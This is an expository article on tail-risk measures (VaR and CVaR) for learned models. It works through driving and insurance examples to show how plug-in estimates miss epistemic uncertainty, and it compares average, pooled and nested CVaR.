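# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in tail-risk measures for learned predictive models

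## Tail risk and the two kinds of uncertainty

A tail-risk measure is a single number for how bad the worst outcomes of a decision could be. The two most common ones, value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), come from finance, where the outcomes are a portfolio's gains and losses. Machine-learning researchers now use them for systems whose rare failures matter more than their average performance, such as medical decision support and self-driving cars. In those systems, the probabilities of the outcomes come from a model fitted to limited data. A bad outcome can therefore appear in the predicted tail because the world is random or because there were too few data to rule it out, and these two causes require different remedies.

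A car, for example, might have to reach the far side of a ridge by either a short road over the pass or a long road around it. Before the car sets off, a learned model predicts what will happen on the short road, including whether the car will crash. This is a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state (position, speed, road condition) and an action (steering, braking). Applying the model repeatedly, each time to the state it just predicted, produces one simulated trip, called a rollout. Among many rollouts, a few end badly.

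The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a series of choices where the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the state records the car's position and speed, how the car got to the bend does not affect what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, so "take the short road and brake early" is one policy and "go round" is another.

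Each trip has a loss L, a number that is larger for worse trips. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards, usually record returns instead. A loss is a return with its sign reversed, so smaller returns are worse.

### VaR and CVaR on twenty trips

Suppose twenty rollouts over the pass give the following losses, in minutes of delay, with a crash counted as 100:

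0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 20, 100

The mean is 9. It does not describe any trip especially well, since most are nearly on time and one is a wreck.

VaR at level τ is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most τ. At τ = 0.10, at most two of the twenty losses may lie above it, so VaR is 10. CVaR at the same level is the mean loss over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. The worst tenth is the two trips with losses of 20 and 100, so CVaR is 60.

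| Outcome-tail level τ | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 28.8 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 16.5 |

As τ shrinks, CVaR rises towards the worst possible loss, and at τ = 1 it is the mean. Some authors label the levels by β = 1 − τ instead. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) does this, so its usual levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 are tails of 10, 5 and 1 per cent. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile.

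The main contribution of Rockafellar and Uryasev was a formula that gives CVaR without anyone having to find VaR first:

CVaR_τ(L) = min over v of { v + E[(L − v)+] / τ }

Here v is a trial threshold, E is the expected value, and (L − v)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds v, or zero if it does not. Raising v by one minute adds one to the first term. It also takes one minute off the excess of every loss above v, which lowers the second term by P(L > v)/τ. Raising v therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction τ of the losses lie above it. The sum stops falling when that fraction drops to τ, which happens at VaR. At that point the second term is the average excess of the tail over VaR, and adding VaR gives the tail mean.

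On the twenty trips with τ = 0.10, the expression equals 90 at v = 0, 61 at v = 8, 60 at v = 10 and v = 20, and 65 at v = 30. The minimum, 60, is the CVaR found by hand. Every v from 10 to 20 attains it, and the smallest such v is the VaR. The expression is convex in v, so any local minimum is also a global one. One can also minimise over v and the decision together, and Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that for a portfolio with sampled outcomes this joint problem reduces to linear programming.

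The common description of CVaR as the average of the losses at or beyond VaR is right for a continuous distribution but can fail for a finite list of losses, such as one from rollouts. On the twenty trips, it would include the loss of 10 and lower the answer from 60 to 43.3. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several similar definitions and showed that they can give different values when single outcomes have positive probability. Their own definition is the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases" (their α is τ), counting only part of the outcome on the boundary if necessary. At τ = 0.12, for instance, the tail holds 2.4 trips, so the loss of 10 gets a weight of 0.4 and CVaR is 51.7. They also proved that this definition agrees with the minimisation formula for any distribution with a finite mean.

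A common shortcut avoids fractions by rounding up. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) estimates CVaR from N losses as the mean of the ⌈τN⌉ largest, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. At τ = 0.12 this includes all three trips and gives 43.3, which is too optimistic. The discrepancy is negligible with thousands of rollouts but not with twenty.

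### Why the mean of the tail is the better measure

If the crash were ten times worse, so that the last loss on the list was 1,000, VaR at τ = 0.10 would still be 10, but CVaR would rise from 60 to 510. VaR marks where the tail begins and does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. This is a drawback in a safety measure because a policy that turns minor accidents into fatal ones can leave VaR unchanged.

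VaR's second fault concerns how risks combine. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Three are straightforward when stated in terms of losses: a position that can never lose anything has no positive risk, doubling every loss doubles the risk, and adding a guaranteed loss of five raises the risk by five. The fourth, subadditivity, requires that the risk of two positions held together never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

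CVaR satisfies all four, as Acerbi and Tasche proved for both discrete and continuous losses, but VaR can fail the fourth. For example, if two cars each crash independently with probability 0.04, at a loss of 100 per crash, then at τ = 0.05 each car alone has a VaR of zero, because its crash probability is below τ. The probability that at least one crashes is 0.0784, which is above τ, so the VaR of the pair is 100. An operator who approved cars one by one on VaR would report no risk for either car but a substantial risk for the fleet. The CVaR of each car is 80, and that of the pair is 103.2, which is less than the sum of 160.

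Löhr and colleagues give an equivalent definition of CVaR as a worst case. It is the highest expected loss an adversary can reach by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, when no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/τ. Each of the twenty trips has probability 0.05, so at τ = 0.10 the adversary can raise it to at most 0.5. The adversary does best by putting half the weight on the crash and half on the loss of 20, which gives an expected loss of 60.

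This gives CVaR some protection against a wrong model, but the adversary can only reweight outcomes the model already allows. If the model assigns zero probability to ice on the pass, reweighting leaves that probability at zero, and CVaR omits crashes on ice however small τ is.

### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true model. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is true, and suitable data would reduce it.

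If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50 per cent, whatever the past tosses were. All the uncertainty about this coin is aleatoric. A second coin has an unknown probability of heads, and before any toss every value from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible. The chance of heads on its first toss is also 50 per cent, so this figure alone does not distinguish the two coins.

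If each coin comes up heads in nine of ten tosses, the forecast for the fair coin stays at 50 per cent, because the result was a fluke, while the forecast for the other coin moves to 83 per cent. The second forecast comes from a posterior, a probability distribution over a model's parameters (usually written θ) after seeing the data. Here θ is the coin's bias, and the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.10. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, it would be about 0.01. A hundred times as much data reduces the standard deviation about tenfold, in line with the 1/√n rate that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives for estimating a coin's bias. Very little epistemic uncertainty is left by then, but the next toss is still random, with roughly one chance in ten of tails.

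*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail as an example of uncertainty without randomness. A reader who doesn't know Swahili may be just as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. A coin toss counts as random only because nobody measures the coin's motion, and someone who knew its full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) states that the distinction is unambiguous only within a stated model of analysis, and that one source of uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. For example, if a model's only inputs are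 a map and a speed, ice on the pass varies randomly from trip to trip, but adding a road-temperature sensor would make much of that variation predictable. The two definitions therefore require a fixed list of inputs and a fixed family of models, and some researchers doubt that they are well defined even then.

The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) pairs aleatoric uncertainty with redundancy and design margins, and epistemic uncertainty with data collection and better models. The car needs winter tyres or the long road if the pass is dangerous because ice forms there at random. If the pass only looks dangerous because the training data include few winter trips, a week of careful test drives might be the better choice.

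The posterior for a coin can be written in one line, but a neural network can have millions of parameters, so engineers have to approximate its posterior. One popular substitute is an ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately on the same task and their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If five networks all put the chance of a crash at about 2 per cent, the data are probably sufficient to estimate it. If their estimates range from nearly zero to 15 per cent, the data are not sufficient. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two parts of epistemic uncertainty: uncertainty about which model in the chosen family is best, and uncertainty about whether the family contains a good model at all. A posterior over θ addresses only the first, and an ensemble can also understate uncertainty, because networks that share the same error will agree on a wrong answer.

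### The tail of which distribution?

For a single event, the two kinds of uncertainty combine. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) observes that when a person bets on one toss of the unfamiliar coin, the randomness of the toss and the doubt about the coin's bias both contribute to the uncertainty about whether it will land heads or tails. A trip over the pass is also a single event, in which the car either crashes or doesn't.

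Suppose the training data include only a few winter trips, and two models fit them about equally well. One gives a 1 per cent chance of a crash and the other 10 per cent. For simplicity, let a crash count as a loss of 100 and any other trip as zero. At τ = 0.05, the correct CVaR is 20 under the first model, because crashes make up a fifth of its worst 5 per cent of trips, and 100 under the second, because crashes make up all of its worst 5 per cent.

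Löhr and colleagues note that CVaR guards against worst-case outcomes "once a distribution is fixed", and here nobody has fixed one. Before computing CVaR, the analyst has to choose which distribution's tail to use. They could treat one model as the truth, average the two models' predictions, or take a tail over the models as well as over the trips. This choice can lead to quite different decisions about the short road, even with the same data and the same definition of CVaR.

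## Why CVaR is usually computed over outcome randomness

Most researchers who optimise CVaR treat one model as true. They fit a model to the data, or assume they have been given a correct one, and average the worst outcomes it predicts. When the model is fitted, the result is called a plug-in estimate. On the winter pass, one model gave a 1 per cent chance of a crash and another gave 10 per cent. An analyst following this convention would keep whichever model fitted slightly better and report a CVaR of either 20 or 100, without telling readers that the other figure was almost as plausible.

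CVaR computed this way accounts for randomness in the trips but not for uncertainty about the model. There are good reasons for this convention, but they hold mainly when data are plentiful. A few short calculations show how much risk it can leave out when data are scarce.

### Where the convention comes from

CVaR is defined for a random loss whose probability distribution is already given. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes a risk measure as a mapping from a random cost to a single number, which can be applied only once the cost has a distribution. That distribution usually comes from a single model, but an analyst could equally use one that accounts for uncertainty about the model. The definition therefore explains the convention of computing CVaR over outcome randomness but doesn't require it.

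Research on Markov decision processes (MDPs) reinforced the habit of computing CVaR over outcome randomness. As Rigter points out, risk-averse methods suit cases where the planner knows the MDP or the learner can gather unlimited experience in it. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) reviews earlier methods for optimising the CVaR of the total return and concludes that they all assume access to the true MDP. This assumption is reasonable when the task is to do well in a simulator, because the simulator is the true MDP and the learner can run it a million times. It is less reasonable when the model is learned from a few hundred real trips.

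A separate literature, on robust MDPs, developed to address ignorance about the MDP. The analyst specifies a set of plausible MDPs, without assigning them probabilities, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst MDP in the set. This method guards against a wrong model but ignores how much individual trips vary. Rigter considers it natural when the same policy will run many times, since good and bad luck then average out. He notes that its main drawback is that one very unlikely MDP in the set can force a policy that does worse in almost all the others. In 2026, Löhr and colleagues still described the two literatures as largely separate.

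Reinforcement learning tools also make CVaR over outcomes easy to compute. Standard methods estimate the expected return of each action, whereas distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns. Once a network outputs that distribution, CVaR takes little extra computation, because it is just the average of the distribution's worst part. But the network outputs a single distribution whether it was trained on twenty trips or twenty thousand, and the width of that distribution does not show how many trips were used.

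A tail over models takes more computation than a tail over outcomes. It also needs a weight for each model, and therefore a prior, which is a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data. *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Jyrkama and Pandey, 2015), a study of pipe failures in nuclear plants, describes the usual approach as a nested simulation. The outer stage draws values for the unknown parameters, and the inner stage simulates random outcomes for each draw. If one model needs 1,000 rollouts for a usable tail, then 1,000 models need a million rollouts. Sequential problems can require even more computation. In the Bayes-adaptive planning of Rigter and colleagues, which covers both kinds of uncertainty, the number of states to search grows exponentially.

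Another reason is philosophical. If a model gives a crash probability of 1 per cent, an operator can check it by counting crashes over several thousand trips. A weight of 50 per cent on one of two models cannot be checked this way, because the road has only one true crash rate, which cannot be sampled repeatedly. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, mention a vigorous debate on this point among risk analysts, some of whom hold that probability is suitable only for variability in the process itself.

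Finally, data can remove epistemic uncertainty, but a learner that avoids unfamiliar situations never collects that data. A self-driving car that avoids every unfamiliar road, for example, cannot learn which ones are safe. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that a risk-seeking agent explores more than a risk-neutral one, while a risk-averse agent prefers to exploit what it already knows. On this view, penalising epistemic uncertainty during training hinders learning, and little should remain to penalise afterwards.

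This last argument assumes that exploration does little harm, and some researchers have rejected the convention in settings where exploration is dangerous. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compare their problem to an experienced driver's first minutes in a rental car. They trained an ensemble of dynamics models in varied practice environments, where crashes did no harm, and then placed the agent in an unfamiliar one. One version of their planner scored each sequence of actions by the worst half of the outcomes that the ensemble predicted. Disagreement among the models widens the spread of those outcomes, so the score reflects epistemic uncertainty as well as outcome randomness. The agent can still learn despite this caution. As it collects data and retrains the models, their predictions narrow and it becomes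 less cautious.

### Twenty trips without a crash

Suppose a car has crossed a hazardous stretch of the pass 20 times without crashing. As before, a crash is a loss of 100 and any other trip is a loss of zero. The observed crash rate is 0/20, so the plug-in probability of a crash is zero. CVaR is then zero at every τ, because the worst outcomes in a list of zeros also average zero. An analyst who lowers τ from 0.05 to 0.001 to be more careful gets the same answer.

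The data support a much weaker conclusion. If the true crash probability is p and trips are independent, the chance of 20 clean trips is (1 − p)^20. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Twenty clean trips are therefore consistent, at the 5 per cent level, with any crash rate below about 14 per cent. For most of that range, the correct CVaR at τ = 0.05 is the maximum of 100.

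| True crash probability | Correct CVaR at τ = 0.05 | Chance of 20 clean trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 82% |
| 0.02 | 40 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 36% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 12% |
| 0.14 | 100 | 5% |

On a road where one trip in twenty ends in a crash, the plug-in estimate of tail risk would be zero in more than a third of such trials. About 300 crash-free trips would be needed to bring the upper bound on the crash rate down to 1 per cent, and even then the correct CVaR could be as high as 20.

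A neural network would rarely output exactly zero, because it smooths across similar situations. This may help if those situations are informative about the hazard, but it can also produce a small estimate that no evidence supports. Löhr and colleagues saw the failure in its simplest form in a simulated driving task, where an agent that minimised CVaR under estimated crash rates drove through the hazard as long as the data contained no crash.

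### A threshold fitted to twenty losses

The plug-in method can go wrong even when the data include bad outcomes and the analyst has chosen the right kind of distribution. Gerrard and Tsanakas studied this problem for insurers, who must hold enough capital to cover their losses in all but, for example, the worst 1 or 0.5 per cent of years. The required capital is a VaR, which the insurer may have to estimate from only a few dozen past losses.

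Suppose losses follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. An analyst computes the sample mean m and sample standard deviation s from 20 past losses. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.326 standard deviations with probability 0.01, so the plug-in VaR at τ = 0.01 is m + 2.326s. The next loss Y should exceed this VaR 1 per cent of the time.

The actual probability is higher and can be calculated exactly. Y and m both vary around μ, with variances σ² and σ²/20, so Y − m has variance 1.05σ². Dividing this difference by s√1.05 gives a quantity that follows a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails because s is itself an estimate and is sometimes too small. Y exceeds the threshold when this quantity exceeds 2.326/√1.05 = 2.270, which happens with probability 0.0175, or about once in 57 times instead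 of the intended once in 100.

Gerrard and Tsanakas give 0.0197 for the same case, because they divide by n rather than n − 1 when estimating the variance, which makes the standard deviation slightly smaller. Their results for other sample sizes show that the problem is worse further out in the tail:

| Number of past losses | Actual failure rate, target 1% | Actual failure rate, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
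| 10 | 3.23% | 1.04% |
| 20 | 1.97% | 0.42% |
| 50 | 1.35% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 1.17% | 0.14% |

With ten losses, a threshold meant to fail once in a thousand times fails about ten times as often.

Errors in the estimated threshold don't cancel, because the tail of a distribution is curved. With 20 losses, a typical error in the threshold is about 0.4σ. A threshold that is 0.4σ too low fails 2.7 per cent of the time and one that is 0.4σ too high fails 0.3 per cent of the time, so the average is 1.5 per cent, above the intended 1 per cent. CVaR depends on the same two estimates, m and s, and is even less certain. At τ = 0.01 its plug-in value is m + 2.665s, with a standard error of roughly half of σ.

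The failure rates in the table do not depend on the true μ and σ, so an analyst can correct for them in advance. To get a true failure rate of 1 per cent from 20 normal losses, using the n − 1 version of s, the analyst has to aim for 0.46 per cent. Gerrard and Tsanakas proved that an increasing transformation of the losses leaves the failure rate unchanged, so the table holds for the heavy-tailed lognormal distribution as well as for the normal. The failure rate does depend on the number of unknown parameters and on the fitting method. For the Weibull distribution with ten losses and a 1 per cent target, maximum likelihood gave a failure rate of 5.3 per cent, while an alternative estimator gave 3.1 per cent.

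These calculations all assume that the analyst knows the correct family of distributions and that conditions do not change. A learned dynamics model has far more than two parameters, and there is no guarantee that its family is correct. The exact correction does not apply to it, and there is little reason to expect its plug-in tail to be more accurate than that of a two-parameter curve.

### Errors that every trip shares

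The failure rates in Gerrard and Tsanakas are averages over many insurers, each with its own data. Some would set the threshold too high and others too low, and a regulator would see the average failure rate. But a fleet of cars running the same software shares one model, so if the model underestimates the danger of the pass, it does so for every car on every trip.

Suppose a fleet will make 1,000 trips over the pass, and the two models from before, with crash rates of 1 and 10 per cent, are equally plausible. The overall chance of a crash on a single trip is 5.5 per cent. But the trips are independent only once the true crash rate is fixed, so an operator who treated them as independent events with a 5.5 per cent probability would wrongly predict a total close to 55. The total will almost certainly be around 10 or around 100, depending on which model is correct.

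| Assumption about the 1,000 trips | Expected crashes | Mean crashes in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% model is true | 10 | 17 |
| Every trip has its own independent 5.5% risk | 55 | 70 |
| The crash rate is 1% or 10%, the same for all trips | 55 | 117 |

Randomness averages out over many trips, and over 1,000 trips it moves the crash rate by less than one percentage point. Uncertainty about the model contributes about 4.5 percentage points, and would contribute the same over a million trips. Randomness may be the larger concern for one private driver, but almost all of the manufacturer's remaining risk is epistemic, and CVaR computed over outcomes from a single model omits it.

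Gerrard and Tsanakas raise a related concern about insurers that share their loss data. Each insurer gets a better estimate and is less likely to fail, but they all depend on the same sample, so they may fail together.

The fleet's operator would at least learn which model was right sooner than the insurers would. If the crash rate were 10 per cent, the probability of 50 trips without a crash would be only 0.5 per cent. But those 50 trips would lead to about five crashes on average, and the knowledge only helps if someone stops the remaining cars in time.

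### How far CVaR protects against a wrong model

A defender of the convention can reply that CVaR already guards against model error. The reply rests on the worst-case definition of CVaR given earlier, known as its dual representation. If P is the distribution of outcomes under the model, then

CVaR_τ(L) = max over Q of { E_Q[L] }, where Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/τ for every outcome ω

Here Q is the adversary's reweighted distribution, and E_Q[L] is the expected loss under it. (For continuous outcomes the constraint applies to densities.)

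Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended this to MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. A trip is a chain of transitions, so its probability is the product of theirs. They showed that the CVaR of the total cost equals the expected cost when an adversary may change the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the factors along any possible trip multiply to at most 1/τ. At τ = 0.05, that limit is 20. If a crash requires first ice and then a skid, the adversary could make the ice 20 times as likely, or make both the ice and the skid about 4.5 times as likely. A policy with low CVaR therefore has a low expected cost under every model within that limit.

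But reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero, as the example of ice on the pass showed. If the plug-in crash probability is zero after 20 clean trips, the worst case within the budget is still no crash. Very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. If the fitted crash probability is 0.1 per cent and the true one is 10 per cent, the adversary at τ = 0.05 can raise the fitted value only to 2 per cent. The plug-in CVaR is then 2, and the correct one is 100. Löhr and colleagues note that, in general, when the estimate is far enough off, the true distribution lies outside the set over which CVaR takes the worst case.

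Another weakness is that the size of the budget depends only on τ. The adversary gets a factor of 20 whether the model was fitted to 20 trips or to 20,000, but an allowance for ignorance should shrink as data accumulate.

The budget also covers only one of the two uncertainties at a time. Rigter and colleagues describe the earlier results as showing that a policy optimised for CVaR is either averse to randomness or robust to model error, depending on how one reads the formula. Suppose the fitted crash probability is 1 per cent, which gives a CVaR of 20 at τ = 0.05. This is the mean loss of the worst 5 per cent of trips if the model is right, or the mean loss over all trips if the true crash probability is 20 per cent. In the second case, however, the worst 5 per cent of trips are all crashes and the correct CVaR is 100, so using the whole budget for model error leaves none for randomness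 in outcomes.

### The case for putting ignorance first

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that epistemic risk matters more than aleatoric risk in reinforcement learning, because most of the uncertainty comes from lack of information about the environment. They think this is especially true in applications such as autonomous driving, where they consider the systems nearly deterministic. If they are right, CVaR computed over outcome randomness captures almost none of the risk in such systems. A deterministic model predicts a single outcome for each policy, so its CVaR equals its mean at every τ, even when little is known about the environment.

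How well driving fits this description depends on what the model can observe. The physics of a car is close to deterministic for a given road surface, but other drivers are less predictable, and ice counts as random for any car that can't sense it. The argument seems strongest for a well-instrumented machine in a controlled setting.

To separate the two kinds of risk, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use a curved utility function instead of CVaR. In terms of losses, this amounts to a penalty D(L) = e^(bL)/b with b > 0, which grows faster than the loss itself. They compare two objectives, both averaged over the posterior on models:

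- Aleatory: the average over models of E[D(L)], with the penalty applied to each outcome.
- Epistemic: the average over models of D(E[L]), with the penalty applied to each model's expected loss.

Suppose one road has a well-measured crash rate of 5.5 per cent, while a second road's crash rate is either 1 or 10 per cent with equal probability. The aleatory objective gives both roads the same score, because a single trip has the same overall chance of a crash on each. With b = 0.1, the epistemic objective gives the first road a penalty of 17.3, based on its expected loss of 5.5, and the second a penalty of 19.1, the average of the penalties for expected losses of 1 and 10. But the epistemic objective gives the same score to a 5.5 per cent chance of a crash and a certain delay of 5.5 minutes.

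Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's description of the aleatory objective as sensitive only to randomness within each MDP is too strong. If every plausible model is deterministic, the expected loss under a model is its loss, so the two objectives are identical. In the nearly deterministic systems that motivate their paper, it therefore matters little where the penalty is applied, but it does matter that the objective averages over several models instead of relying on one.

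The experiments compared policies of each kind on two small test problems, a chain of states and a stopping problem. When the agent faced the same environment throughout, the epistemic policies ended up behaving much like risk-neutral ones, because the agent had little left to learn about the environment. This supports the conventional view that epistemic risk becomes negligible with enough data. In a second version, the agent started each episode in a randomly drawn environment without knowing which one. In this version of the chain problem, only the epistemic method found a good risk-averse policy.

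The second version is closer to a car that drives on a new road every day, but its uncertainty is harder to classify. The environment changes at random between episodes, so someone who looks at the whole series could call the uncertainty aleatoric. But an agent that makes one decision in one unknown environment cannot rely on that series and must act before the data arrive.

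## Writing a risk measure that covers one or both uncertainties

An analyst who has several plausible models of a road can compute at least six tail figures from the same data. The figures differ in which uncertainties they cover and in the order of the calculation. Even with only two plausible models, they can range from 20 to 100.

### Six figures from two models

Suppose a crash causes a loss of 100 and any other trip causes no loss. One model gives a crash probability of 0.01 and the other gives 0.20. The analyst assigns a belief of 0.9 to the first model and 0.1 to the second, so the mean loss is 2.9. The models and beliefs could come from a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble. The outcome-tail level τ is 0.05. Some of the figures also average over the worst plausible models. The fraction of models included in that average is the model-tail level κ, which is also 0.05 here.

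Below, L_θ is the loss when model θ is true, and L is the loss when the analyst does not know which model is true.

| Figure | Definition | At first | After ten clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in CVaR | CVaR_τ(L_θ) for the most probable θ | 20 | 20 |
| Average CVaR | mean over θ of CVaR_τ(L_θ) | 28 | 21.0 |
| Pooled CVaR | CVaR_τ(L) | 58 | 24.9 |
| CVaR over models of the mean loss | CVaR_κ over θ of E[L_θ] | 20 | 5.9 |
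| Nested CVaR | CVaR_κ over θ of CVaR_τ(L_θ) | 100 | 40.8 |
| Worst case over a credal set | largest CVaR_τ(L_θ) for any θ in the set | 100 | 100, if both models stay in the set |

The plug-in CVaR uses only the most probable model, so it is 20, as before. The 10 per cent probability assigned to the dangerous model has no effect on it.

To get the average CVaR, the analyst computes the CVaR under each model, 20 and 100, and weights the two by belief. The result, 28, is the expected value of the CVaR under the true model. The weakness of this average is that a low tail risk under one model offsets a high tail risk under another. Löhr and colleagues reject a similar average, over patients instead of models, because small errors on most patients can offset large errors on a few.

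To calculate the pooled CVaR, the analyst reverses the order, first averaging the models' predictions and then taking the tail of the pooled distribution. Averaging gives a crash probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, so crashes make up 58 per cent of the worst 5 per cent of trips in this distribution. Rigter and colleagues optimise the pooled CVaR in their Bayes-adaptive planning method.

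The fourth figure averages the losses over trips within each model and takes the tail only over models. The mean loss is 1 under the first model and 20 under the second, and the worst 5 per cent of the belief lies entirely on the second, so the CVaR over models is 20. It matches the plug-in CVaR only by coincidence. *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (2016) proposes this figure for one-off decisions, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same order of calculation for sequences of decisions. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also define it and call it Bayesian epistemic CVaR. Their formula selects the MDPs with the lowest expected return, however likely those are, although they describe the measure as performance on the least likely MDPs.

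Nested CVaR takes the CVaR over trips under each model, then the CVaR of those values over the models. The two models have CVaRs of 20 and 100, and the worst 5 per cent of the belief again lies on the dangerous one, so the nested CVaR is 100. The last figure is the worst case over a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the analyst regards as plausible without putting weights on them. It is the highest CVaR that any distribution in the set gives.

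Ten trips without a crash have a probability of 0.904 under the first model and 0.107 under the second, so the belief in the dangerous model falls from 0.1 to 0.013. This brings the pooled CVaR close to the plug-in figure, but the nested CVaR is still about twice the plug-in figure. Under the worst-case definition of CVaR, when the tail is over models, an adversary may multiply the belief in any model by up to 1/κ, which is 20. The belief of 0.013 becomes 0.26, and the nested CVaR is 0.26 × 100 + 0.74 × 20 = 40.8.

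### The part of the tail that comes from ignorance

The pooled CVaR can never be lower than the average CVaR, and the proof needs only the minimum formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. CVaR is the minimum of an expression over all thresholds v, so for any model θ and any single v,

CVaR_τ(L_θ) ≤ v + E[(L_θ − v)+] / τ

Averaging both sides over the posterior turns the left side into the average CVaR. On the right, the average of the models' expected excesses is the expected excess under the pooled distribution:

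average CVaR ≤ v + E[(L − v)+] / τ

This holds for every v, including the v that makes the right side smallest. At that v, the right side is the pooled CVaR.

The proof also shows that the gap arises because the pooled calculation has to use one threshold for both models. The best threshold is 0 under the safe model, where the expression equals 20, and 100 under the dangerous model, where it equals 100. The best shared threshold is 0, which makes the dangerous model's expression 400, or 300 above its minimum. Since the belief in this model is 0.1, the pooled figure is 30 higher than the average. After ten clean trips, the belief falls to 0.013 and the gap to 3.9.

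The threshold v can be read as a reserve that an operator sets aside before the trip, with the operator paying 20 for each unit of loss the reserve fails to cover. The pooled CVaR is the operator's lowest expected cost if they must choose the reserve without knowing the true model, and the average CVaR is their expected cost if they learn the model first. The gap of 30 is the expected saving from learning the model, so it is reasonable to call it the part of the tail risk that comes from not knowing the model.

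A well-known formula splits entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, in the same way. The entropy of the pooled prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a remainder due to their disagreement. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive this split from an expected loss and argue that measures of the two uncertainties follow from the choice of loss. On that view, two analysts who care about different losses can correctly report different epistemic shares. For the two-model road, epistemic uncertainty accounts for about 23 per cent of the entropy but 52 per cent of the pooled CVaR. Their derivation covers strictly proper losses, for which a forecaster does best only by reporting the true belief. CVaR is not an expected loss of that kind, so its split is analogous to theirs but not a special case of it.

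The gap can also be zero when the models disagree. Suppose the two crash probabilities were 0.01 and 0.04, with equal belief in each. The CVaRs would be 20 and 80, which average 50, and the pooled crash probability of 0.025 also gives a CVaR of 50. The gap is zero because the best threshold is 0 under both models, so knowing the true model would not change the operator's reserve. Because the gap can miss such disagreement, an analyst should report both the gap and the spread of the models' CVaRs.

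In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) compared average, nested and pooled CVaR on simulated data. They mixed 100 normal distributions with random means, variances and weights, and repeated this 100 times. The average CVaR understated the pooled CVaR, especially for small tails, and the nested CVaR came closer. The inequality guarantees the understatement for any mixture. Whether nested CVaR comes closer depends on the mixture, because it can lie above or below pooled CVaR.

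### When the nested figure is lower than the pooled one

A nested CVaR, which takes the CVaR across models of each model's own CVaR, can be less cautious than a single CVaR of the losses pooled across models. Take two equally likely models and set all levels to 0.5, so that each CVaR averages the worst half. Under the first model, a trip loses 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its CVaR is 2. Under the second, every trip loses 3, so its CVaR is 3. The worst half of the models is the second model alone, so the nested CVaR is 3. The pooled CVaR is 3.7, because the worst half of the pooled losses also includes the first model's losses of 10.

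In the pooled distribution, a loss of 10 has probability 0.05 and a loss of 3 has probability 0.5. The worst half of the trips contains all the losses of 10 and most of the losses of 3, so the pooled CVaR is (0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 3) / 0.5 = 3.7. The nested calculation discards the first model because its tail is lower on average, and so leaves out the losses of 10.

Nested CVaR always lies between the average CVaR and the pooled CVaR at the much smaller level κτ. The lower bound holds because a tail mean over models is at least as high as the plain mean. The upper bound holds because, in the worst-case definition, the adversary may multiply the probability of a model by at most 1/κ and the probability of an outcome within it by at most 1/τ, so the probability of any model-outcome pair grows by a factor of at most 1/(κτ). With both levels at 0.05, the combined level is 0.0025, so an operator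 who sets two 5 per cent levels might be planning for something close to the worst trip in 400.

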